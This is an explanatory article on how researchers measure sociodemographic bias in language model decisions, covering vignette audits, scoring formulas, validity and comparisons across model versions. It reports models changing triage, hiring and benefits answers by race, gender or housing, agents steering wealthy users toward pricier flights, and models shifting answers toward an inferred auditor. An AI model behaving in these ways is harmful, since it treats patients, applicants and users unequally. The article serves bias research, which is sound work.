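# Measuring how language model decisions vary with a person's sociodemographic traits, and comparing the results across model versions

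## What is being measured, and what "validated" can mean

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text, including decisions when someone asks for them. To test a model for sociodemographic bias, a researcher gives it a short case that calls for a decision, then gives it the same case with one fact about the person changed, such as race, gender, income or housing. If the decision changes more often than chance would explain, the model is responding to that fact. Researchers have applied this design to emergency triage, psychiatric diagnosis and hiring. Some researchers now also use it to compare model versions, since they can give the same cases to each new model.

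*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) includes one such case. The study gave nine models short written cases, or vignettes. In this one, a 40-year-old patient has vomiting and diarrhea and appears weak. The model must decide, among other things, whether a mental health assessment is indicated. The control version states no trait, and each other version adds a label.

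| Version | Trait stated | Mental health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Control case | None | Not indicated |
| Label "Black" | Race | Indicated |
| Label "unhoused" | Housing | Indicated |

At least five of the nine models switched their answer in this way. Two physicians who reviewed the case found no clinical reason for the assessment.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that if two texts differ only in a demographic detail and the diagnoses differ, the detail caused the difference, but the design cannot reveal why. However, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can produce different answers on different runs, and a changed answer from a single run may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the example from Omar and colleagues, because five or more models agreed, although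 the researchers picked the example for that agreement.

A change from the control case also doesn't show a difference between groups. For example, adding the label "heterosexual" changed the model's answer for the same patient to "indicated", and did so again for a 45-year-old whose back hurt after lifting a heavy box. Few people would call this bias against heterosexual patients. The model may treat sexual orientation as relevant whenever an emergency note mentions it. To claim that a model treats Black patients differently from White patients, one has to compare the Black version of a case with the White version, not with a version that omits race.

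### Correspondence audits

The method is older than language models. British researchers were already using what economists call correspondence audits to study discrimination in 1970. In these audits, researchers send employers applications from invented people, vary the trait of interest, and count the replies. Earlier audits in the United States had mostly sent trained actors to interviews. Paper applications remove two problems with using actors, who differ from one another and know what the study is about.

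In the best-known American example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took first names from Massachusetts birth records, kept those far more common in one racial group than in the other, and asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but which many respondents did not recognize as Black. For most advertisements, they sent four résumés, two with each kind of name, and assigned the names at random. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

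That gap came from 157 advertisements, of which 111 favored White names and 46 favored Black names. At the other 88% of advertisements, the two groups fared equally, nearly always because nobody got a call. Bertrand and Mullainathan also listed limitations of their design. It measured callbacks rather than hiring or wages, and it conveyed race only through names. An employer may overlook a name, and Black applicants with less distinctive names may fare differently. Any language model test that conveys race through names shares this second limitation.

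*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) applied the method to individual companies. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, with up to 125 jobs per firm and, in most cases, four pairs of applications per job. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap was 2.1 points after adjustment for the other traits the researchers varied. Because each firm received many applications, the researchers could estimate the gap at each one, and the gaps differed widely. They identified 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants, using a threshold at which they expected about one of the 23 to be a false positive. The average gender gap was close to zero, but only because some firms favored men and others favored women. An average over many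 vignettes or many models can hide opposing differences in the same way.

Language model audits replace the employer with a model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took their names and résumé-building rules from these field experiments and asked 14 models for a one-word decision on whether to offer each applicant a phone screen. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the field experiments had to give their applications different histories and layouts. But a model that starts each request afresh can receive an exact counterfactual pair, two inputs identical except for the trait under test, as many times as the budget allows. The drawback is that the audit doesn't observe a real hiring decision. Unlike the employers in Boston and Chicago, who believed they were filling a job, the model is answering a test prompt that instructs it to act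 as a hiring manager.

### The person decided about and the user

In all of these examples, somebody judges a third party. A language model may also respond to the race, gender or income of its user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI distinguished two kinds of fairness. Third-person fairness is owed to people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants, and first-person fairness is owed to the user. They argued that the user deserved more attention because people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

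Researchers tested whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names by regenerating responses to real requests under different stored names. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly between male and female names. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs overall, though the average exceeded 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. These rates are low, but they measure how ChatGPT answers its users, not how the same models would triage a patient or rank an applicant.

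Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that a model might never recommend against a Black applicant and still give more hedged career guidance, or worse medical advice, to users whose names or ways of writing suggest lower status. Scores from audits of a model's decisions about third parties and scores from audits of its responses to users therefore cannot substitute for each other.

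Users also ask models for decisions about themselves, so this distinction doesn't match the one between decisions and conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) put questions to seven models on behalf of users of different ages, genders and races, including yes-or-no questions about whether to seek medical attention and whether the user should receive government benefits. The answers are as easy to count as triage decisions, but here the person being decided about is the user.

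An auditor also cannot remove the user from the test. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the default prompt in an audit implies a particular kind of user, and the model's answers shift when the implied user changes. The evidence concerns political questions, so how far it applies to triage or hiring is unknown. Still, a control case is neutral only about the patient, because the model can infer who is asking.

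### Reliability and validity

Authors can mean different things when they call a test validated. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), which reran an emergency-department benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-5, refers to "validated benchmarking work", "physician-validated" vignettes and a "fixed pipeline". A physician can confirm that a vignette is medically sound, but whether the differences between a model's answers measure bias is a separate question. Psychologists have long built tests for things they cannot observe directly, and they have their own terms for this question.

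Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. In their 2024 emergency study, Omar and colleagues ran each version of each case once per model, and they acknowledge that they did not control for variation between runs. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) repeated every combination of case and description ten times, which shows how much the answers vary when the text stays the same. Averaging over hundreds of vignettes also reduces noise, so a large gap can still be meaningful even when each version is run only once. Single runs are a bigger problem for small gaps and for claims about individual cases.

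A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. Bias is a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

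The overall bias score in the 2024 emergency study shows how construct validity can become a problem. For each group, Omar and colleagues took the difference between the group's average answer and the control average, ignored its sign, and then averaged over the groups:

$$B = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \left| m_g - m_0 \right|$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, $m_g$ is the average answer for group $g$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $m_0$ is the average for the control cases. Suppose a model recommended a mental health assessment in 10% of control cases and in 30% of cases under every label. Then $B$ would be 0.20, or 20%, although the gap between any two groups would be zero. The score would reflect sensitivity to labels rather than unequal treatment of the groups. The study also reports that LGBTQIA+ patients received the recommendation more often than heterosexual patients did, so its results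 are not of this kind. But we need a direct comparison between groups to see this, because $B$ alone would not distinguish the two situations.

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items cover the important parts of what the test is about. Two board-certified physicians reviewed 200 of the 500 emergency vignettes to check that the cases were clinically sound, contained no stray sociodemographic details and matched the mix of complaints in real emergency departments. Fewer than 5% needed revision. This is useful evidence, but coverage also depends on how difficult the cases are. When McCalla and colleagues gave ten model configurations clear-cut descriptions of anorexia nervosa, the models almost always made that diagnosis, whoever the patient was. With ambiguous descriptions, they made it 23.6% of the time on average, and large differences by race and gender appeared that a test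 made only of clear-cut cases would have missed.

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Its counterpart, discriminant validity, means that they agree less well with measures of something else. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues, or ways of conveying a user's traits, and found that results correlated strongly across cues but that the differences between groups depended on the cue. In their example, a health question put to Gemma 3 27B, only names produced a gap between men and women. The model answered "yes" when it had no information about the user. If the user stated a gender outright ("I am ..."), the answer became "no" for women, men and non-binary users alike. If the user gave a name, the answer became "no" for female and unisex names but stayed "yes" for male ones. If the question followed an earlier conversation written by a person from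 any of the three groups, the answer stayed "yes".

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports that ten models recommended mental health assessments more often for unhoused patients of every race, as the emergency study had found. But the two tests share much of their design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the tests had been less alike.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome that matters. There is some evidence of it for human audits: Kline and colleagues cite work in which unequal callbacks predicted later hiring decisions. For a language model, the equivalent would be evidence that a gap on vignettes predicts a gap in the care or jobs people receive where an institution uses that model. Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they measured.

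### Versions, names and post-training

To compare versions, an auditor has to know which version answered. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says it will not change. Weeber and colleagues used the July 18, 2024 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. An alias is a model name that the provider may point to different versions over time. Researchers who record only an alias may not know later which version they tested, though the date of access helps narrow it down.

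A family name can also cover several models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document that describes the model and its safety tests, lists one GPT-5 model as the successor to GPT-4o and another as the successor to o3, an earlier reasoning model. The description "GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which GPT-5 model was tested.

Much of what changes between versions comes from post-training, which turns a model into an assistant after its initial training on text. Eloundou and colleagues give an example in which the user typed only "44:4". Before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers, GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told a user named Anthony that it had to do with genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. Across four models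 and a range of tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning. The same underlying model can therefore give very different results depending on its post-training. The study measured stereotyping by user name, however, so decisions about third parties may not improve by as much.

### Three views of the same tests

Some researchers think a fixed, expert-checked test can track models from release to release. McCalla and colleagues offer their vignettes as a baseline, and Omar and colleagues concluded from their rerun that GPT-5 showed no improvement over GPT-4o.

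Others hold that a result reflects the test as much as the model. Weeber and colleagues reached different conclusions about bias in the same models when they changed only the cue.

A third position is that an audit's findings apply only to the model version tested. Gao and colleagues' results support this, since the only 2023 model they tested favored White names and no later model did so to a significant degree.

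These positions differ on three questions. The first is when a difference between groups is an error, given that unhoused people, for instance, do have higher rates of depression. The second is whether models have changed in a consistent direction, when a medical rerun shows no improvement and a hiring audit shows a reversal. The third is what must hold before anyone can compare two versions' scores. Testing specialists call this the problem of measurement invariance, which here means whether the test relates to bias in the same way for both models.

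## How the tests convey a trait and score the change in a decision

In December 2023, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. The paper describes a general method for testing the decisions of language models. The researchers regarded audits of real deployments as the gold standard, but such audits are expensive, raise privacy problems and can't cover uses that don't exist yet. So they had a language model write hypothetical decisions across many areas of life.

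### Building the questions

The researchers gave a language model a few examples of decisions, such as financial and legal ones, and asked for more. They fed its answers back to it until they had 96 topics. For each topic, the model then wrote a template containing a paragraph about a person, with placeholders for age, race and gender, and a yes-or-no question for the decision-maker. In one template, a firm must decide whether to offer a job to an accountant with glowing references but little experience. "Yes" always had to be the good outcome for the person, so that a higher chance of "yes" would mean better treatment.

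Tamkin and colleagues read all 96 templates and dropped 26. Some of those dropped mentioned children, which would have produced phrases like "a 90-year-old child", and in others "yes" was not clearly good for anyone. The remaining 70 cover decisions ranging from organ transplants and parole to refunds and romantic dates. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100, in steps of ten), three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 questions. In a second set, they replaced the race and gender labels with names.

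Paid raters judged whether the questions were well written, sensible and free of formatting errors. Their 405 ratings averaged 4.76 out of 5 but covered only the quality of the writing. Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that the raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios.

The last step was to record the decisions. As it writes, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Tamkin and colleagues worded the prompt so that the next word would almost certainly be "yes" or "no", and recorded the probability of "yes". They could then see how close a decision was without running the same question many times.

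### Three scores

A researcher can turn these probabilities into a score in several ways. Suppose a model decides on two loan applications, and the researcher varies only the applicant's race. The invented percentages below give the probability that the model approves the loan.

| Application | No race stated | Black applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Second | 90% | 80% | 90% |
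| Average | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The simplest score is the gap, the difference between two groups' average rates:

$$\text{gap} = \bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B$$

The gap here is 75 − 75 = 0 percentage points because the Black applicant is 10 points ahead on the first application and 10 points behind on the second.

The second score uses odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". An approval rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and a rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds difference compares the logarithms of the odds for each of the $N$ cases and averages the results:

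$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{p_{iA}}{1-p_{iA}} - \ln\frac{p_{iB}}{1-p_{iB}}\right]$$

The first application contributes +0.44 and the second −0.81, so $L$ is about −0.18, which indicates a disadvantage for Black applicants. The second application has the larger effect because the fall from 90% to 80% doubles the chance of refusal.

The third score is the mean absolute deviation from the control case. It measures how far each labeled version moves from the version with no trait stated, whichever way it moves:

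$$D = \frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left|p_{ig} - p_{i0}\right|$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups and $p_{i0}$ is the probability for the control case. The four deviations are 20, 10, 10 and 0 points, so $D$ is 10 points. The bias score $B$ in the 2024 emergency study by Omar and colleagues is similar to $D$, but it averages over cases before taking the absolute value. For these two applications $B$ would be 5 points, because opposite changes within a group cancel.

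For the same six probabilities, the gap is therefore zero, the log-odds difference shows a disadvantage for Black applicants, and the deviation has no direction. The gap shows how many more loans one group would receive. The log-odds difference is better for detecting an influence on decisions that are already nearly certain, because their percentages can change only slightly. The deviation measures how much the decision changes when race appears in the text at all.

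Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds because the gap in approval rates can't show much favoritism when a model already approves 95% of applicants. But a large log-odds difference can matter very little in practice. A change from 99.99% to 99.5% is a log-odds difference of 3.9, while a change from 50% to 73% is only 1.0. For the same reason, when two model versions have different overall approval rates, one can look more biased by the gap and the other by the log-odds difference.

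To estimate the effect of each trait across all 70 scenarios, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates an average effect from variation between scenarios:

$$y = X\beta + Zu + \varepsilon$$

The vector $y$ contains the log-odds of "yes" for each question. The coefficients in $\beta$ give the average effect of each age, gender and race, those in $u$ show how individual scenarios depart from that average, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. Tamkin and colleagues call each coefficient a discrimination score. A score of zero means no difference in treatment from the baseline, a 60-year-old White man, and a positive score means better treatment. Because the data contain every combination of traits, subtracting averages gave almost the same estimates.

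*The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (2024) scores the same questions by subtracting the lowest probability of "yes" for any group from the highest, then averaging over scenarios. With 135 combinations of age, gender and race, this score will be well above zero even if the differences are random, because it compares only the two most extreme groups. The paper also criticizes relying on the first word of the answer, because the probabilities of that word may be a poor guide to the model's real uncertainty and because most people who ask for a decision get a longer answer.

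### Results from Claude 2.0 and later models

Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. It answered more favorably for women, non-binary people and all four non-White groups than for the 60-year-old White man, and less favorably for people over 60. The advantage for women was about 0.3 on the log-odds scale, which Eloundou and colleagues describe as a roughly 34% advantage. The 34% is an increase in odds, so it would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 57%.

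The researchers then rewrote the questions in six ways to see whether the pattern depended on the wording. They put the questions in the first person, turned them into formal lists of facts or lists of pros and cons, added emotional language, added typos, and inserted phrases that hinted at a prejudiced decision-maker. The differences kept the same direction, but emotional language made them larger and the formal lists made them smaller.

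These results come from one model that newer ones have long since replaced, and they don't generalize to all models of the period. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) contrasts them with a 2024 study by Lippens, in which GPT-4 rated résumés with African American and Moroccan names less favorably. The two studies used different models and tests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Christian and Mazor later examined the questions themselves and excluded five of the 70 scenarios. In two, "yes" was bad for the person because it meant blocking a caller's future calls or permanently suspending someone's account. In a third, the gender label described a therapist and the race label described the patient. The other two made no sense as decisions.

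More seriously, the language model that filled in the templates had often changed other words too. In a scenario about joining the military, it described a 60-year-old White woman as "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman as "young". Christian and Mazor took each set of questions that should have differed only by race, removed the race term, and checked whether the remaining text was identical. It differed in 91.48% of the sets. Most of the 9,450 questions therefore did not form true counterfactual pairs, and the other words may have caused some of the differences in Claude 2.0's answers.

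The main finding on race may still be right. Christian and Mazor rebuilt 65 of the scenarios so that a program inserted the traits and nothing else changed. They left out age because many combinations were absurd, such as a 100-year-old recruit. They tested this version on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Both models gave more favorable answers for Black people, as Claude 2.0 had.

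A second reanalysis, *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable to the original method. It tested whether changing race, gender or age moves a model's answer more than a harmless rewording of similar length, using the original 70 scenarios and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. On the larger model, the label "Black" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which is large for these tests. But none of the 14 comparisons, on either model, showed a significantly larger change than rewording did.

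This doesn't prove that the labels have no effect, because the researchers tested how much the answers moved and not whether they moved in a consistent direction. Rewording could raise some answers and lower others, while a race label raises most of them, and the two effects could still look equally large on this test. With only 70 scenarios per comparison, the test could also miss moderate effects. The result does show that a large raw change in the answers is weak evidence of a label's effect without some measure of how much the model reacts to any change in the text.

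The choice of score also affects conclusions about remedies. Tamkin and colleagues reduced Claude 2.0's average discrimination score to about 0.15 by telling it that discrimination was illegal or that it should ignore demographic details, and its decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 similar instructions and measured the mean absolute deviation, in log-odds, from its decisions on a version of the prompt with no race or gender.

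| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from those the model gave when it really had no information about race or gender. A researcher could therefore call the instructions a partial success or a failure, depending on which of these two effects they measured. Some of the deviations from the no-information answers may involve decisions that were nearly certain either way, where a change of several units makes little practical difference.

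### Labels, names and conversations

All of these scores depend on how the prompt conveys the trait. An explicit label states it unambiguously, but people seldom describe themselves or others as "a 30-year-old white female accountant". A name is more natural but only suggests the trait. In the 2023 study, replacing labels with names made the differences by race in Claude 2.0's decisions much smaller, and the difference between Black and White people was no longer statistically significant.

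A user's own writing is a subtler cue. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested it with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same person had then asked it. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, political facts and salaries. A physician checked the medical questions to make sure the right answer didn't depend on who was asking.

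The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and reported two results for each topic. The first was sensitivity, the share of questions on which a model's answers differed significantly between two groups. Llama 3 gave Black and White users different answers on a little under half of the medical questions. The second was bias, a consistent shift in one direction across all questions on a topic. These shifts were often small, and the largest difference in recommended salary was just over $400. Both models were also less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified for a government benefit than to tell men, although the eligibility rules do not depend on gender.

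The sensitivity figures probably overstate how often a person's traits would change a model's answer in ordinary use. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers kept the questions on which each model was least certain, because those answers are the easiest to change. They also counted a question as sensitive at the 5% significance level, so about one question in 20 would qualify by chance.

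Real conversations make the test more realistic, but they also don't form counterfactual pairs, in which only the trait differs. Two people differ in what they talk about and how they write, and some state their identity outright. The researchers controlled for the type of conversation, but not for its subject. Nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

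### Do different cues give the same answer?

Weeber and colleagues used many of the same questions to compare cues directly. They conveyed age, gender or race through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. The name or statement appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user writes anything. The earlier conversations came from real people or from a language model imitating them. The experiment covered seven models and 1,666 questions and produced more than ten million responses.

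Across questions, the results from any two cues correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96, mostly because the answers depend more on the question than on the cue. If a symptom is alarming, for example, a model will tell almost anyone to see a doctor, whatever the cue. A bias test depends on the small differences between groups that remain when the question is the same, and the cues disagreed on these.

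Weeber and colleagues checked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. Names in the system prompt produced such differences in one combination, and explicit statements in the user's message produced them in 20. Real conversations, which the researchers considered the most realistic cue, produced them in nine. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences between groups under any other cue.

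The direction of an effect can also change with the cue. When users stated their age, the models more often told older users to seek medical attention and recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for them. In Kearney and colleagues' study, which relied on real conversations, the models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor and suggested lower salaries for them. The two studies tested different models, so the cue may not be the only reason for the difference. Weeber and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to take the trait into account. For example, someone who writes "I am 60" before asking about a salary may seem to be offering their age as evidence of relevant experience.

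A result obtained with labels may carry over to a hospital that enters race or housing status in a form, because the model would see the same kind of statement there. It is much weaker evidence about how a chatbot treats a user whose background it can only infer.

### Names in ChatGPT's memory

Chatbots can also store facts about their users. When Eloundou and colleagues did their study at OpenAI, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of conversations. It could get the name from Memory, a feature that saves details from earlier chats, or from custom instructions, a profile the user writes.

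The researchers collected 1.1 million real first messages and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or identifying medical symptoms. They used only first messages because a user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply. For each message, they generated new responses under names typical of different groups. They took 30 names from US Social Security records to compare men and women, and used another 320 to compare races. They compared races within the same gender, for example responses to Black women's names with responses to White women's names.

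Unlike a loan decision, an open-ended response has no "yes" to count, so the researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rate pairs of responses. One message in the study requested "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects differed between users named Ashley and users named Anthony. A pair in which Ashley gets education projects and Anthony gets engineering projects fits a harmful stereotype.

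But a pair can fit a stereotype by accident. Suppose the model gives both users education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time. A quarter of all pairs will then match the stereotype, and another quarter will reverse it, although the name has no effect. The score for a message therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

$$h = P(\text{pair fits the stereotype}) - P(\text{pair reverses it})$$

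In this example $h$ is zero, as it should be. The score for a model is the average of $h$ over many messages.

The researchers also had to correct how GPT-4o rated the responses. When the prompt showed which response had gone to which group, GPT-4o labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again when the groups were swapped. The researchers therefore hid which group had received each response and had GPT-4o infer which response a stereotype would assign to which group. GPT-4o rated each pair twice, once in each order.

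To test GPT-4o as a rater, the researchers asked people of varied backgrounds to judge samples of the same kind of pairs. The table shows how strongly GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating, and how often the two agreed in direction.

| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
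| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The gender results thus have good support, but the results for Hispanic users have very little. Llama 3.1 405B might have been a better rater for the Hispanic and White comparison, where it reached a correlation of 0.69, although it did slightly worse than GPT-4o on gender. The human check was needed to discover that a rater's reliability could differ so much between traits.

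The study covered six OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (the oldest), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories had an unusually high rate of gender stereotypes, while the other five models averaged below 1% on every task.

Where ChatGPT stored the name also mattered. GPT-4o mini had its highest rates on the same tasks with Memory and custom instructions, but the rates were about twice as high with Memory. GPT-3.5 Turbo predated Memory, so the researchers could compare all six models only through custom instructions. Small changes in the message could matter even more. Changing "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects" eliminated the difference between Ashley and Anthony.

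Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for patterns they hadn't specified in advance. For example, it rated GPT-4o mini's language as simpler for women's names in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only moderately with its judgments about simple language, and the researchers treat this part of the study as a proof of concept. Their method also can't detect bias from how people write or what they ask about, because the test changes only the name and keeps the message the same.

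### Wealth in a profile or an inbox

An assistant with access to a user's email has far more evidence of that user's traits than a name provides. In October 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents recommend more expensive flights to wealthy users. The reports were based on *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University that covers 13 models and about 325,000 runs.

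The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, by combining five traits with two values each: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Half of the users were wealthy and half were in financial trouble, and the two halves matched on the other four traits. Every user made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The agent then chose five flights from a fixed list of 200, with prices from $91 to $883. The score is a gap in dollars instead of percentage points:

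$$\Delta = \bar{c}_{\text{wealthy}} - \bar{c}_{\text{poor}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of the recommended flights. The researchers ran similar tests with health insurance and graduate programs. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every area where the results were usable. When the models had access to the full profile, the price gap for flights was $198 for Claude Opus 4.8, $107 for GPT-5 and $92 for GPT-5.5.

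Compared with control agents given no information about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 less expensive for poor ones. So most of the gap came from steering wealthy users toward expensive flights. It is unclear whether this harms them, since some may prefer a better seat. The harm is much clearer when a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent recommends a different one.

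The size of the gap depended on what the agent could read and what the user requested:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | $198 | $177 |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 |
| Whole inbox | $59 | $91 |
| User asks for the cheapest flight | $20 | $208 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the larger gap in the first two rows, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has the larger gap in the last two, so how two models rank can depend on the cue and the request. The researchers suggest that two emails had a stronger effect than a whole inbox because the agents opened the financial emails first, and anything they read afterward diluted the information about wealth.

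Hiding information helped only if it was the right information. When the researchers blocked the financial part of the profile, the gap for flights nearly vanished. When they blocked the user's job instead, most of the gap remained, and GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose by 40%. (The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) attributes this figure to GPT-5, but the preprint gives it for GPT-5.5.)

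The users and flights were fictional. Each user was either clearly rich or clearly in trouble, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be among people with ordinary incomes. According to The News International, OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

Two of the models had almost no gap for flights, for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, looked up the user's finances in only 30.2% of runs, so it often lacked the information it would have needed to treat users differently. GPT-5-nano found the information but barely used it. Priyanshu and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they recorded what each agent looked up as well as what it recommended. Both models would have seemed equally fair from the recommendations alone, but a version of Qwen3.5-2B that was better at finding information might well favor expensive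 flights for rich users.

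## The case for rerunning one expert-checked test on every new model

When a provider replaces a model, a hospital that uses it needs to know whether the new version treats patients more equally than the old one. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York propose running the same test on each model to find out. As in a counterfactual pair, only one thing changes, but here it is the model instead of the label. If two models are given the same cases, labels, questions and scoring, and one responds more strongly to the labels, the difference must come from the models. If researchers wrote a new test for every release, they couldn't separate a change in the model from a change in the test.

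A fixed test is also cheap to repeat, because physicians check the cases once and testing another model then costs little more than the queries. In Mount Sinai's press release *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), senior author Eyal Klang calls the Mount Sinai work "a framework for AI assurance", meaning testing that shows whether a system is fit to use. Klang wants to identify when a model changes its recommendation because of a patient's background rather than medical need, so that developers and hospitals can adjust training, prompts and oversight.

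### The emergency-department benchmark

Omar and colleagues released the first version in October 2024. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the 500 vignettes in batches of ten, from a prompt with rules and example cases. Each vignette gives the patient's age, main complaint, medical history, examination findings and vital signs. The researchers based the mix of complaints and ages on published studies of US emergency visits. They left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the test because it had written the cases.

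Each model answered four multiple-choice questions about every patient:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Triage priority | Non-urgent; urgent |
| Further testing | None; basic tests such as blood work; basic imaging such as an X-ray; advanced imaging such as a CT scan |
| Treatment | Outpatient care; observation; admission to a ward; admission to intensive care |
| Mental health assessment | Not indicated; indicated |

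Each of the nine models answered four questions about 24 versions of 500 cases, for a total of 432,000 answers. One version of each case was a control, and the other 23 each had a different label for gender identity, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status or sexual orientation. Eight models were open-source. The ninth was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers queried on September 23 and 24, 2024.

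### How small a difference the test can detect

To decide how many vignettes they needed, Omar and colleagues used Cohen's $h$. This is a measure of the difference between two proportions that gives more weight to a change of a few points when the proportions are close to 0% or 100%:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

They aimed to detect an $h$ of 0.2, which corresponds to a rise from 50% to 60% or from 5% to about 10%. They accepted a 5% risk of a false positive and wanted 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. The standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

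$$n = 2\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta}}{h}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.2}\right)^2 = 392$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Omar and colleagues report needing only 252 cases, which is the number required for an $h$ of 0.25. The discrepancy doesn't matter in practice because they used 500. With 500 cases, the test can detect an $h$ as small as about 0.18 with 80% power, for example a rise from 10% to 16%.

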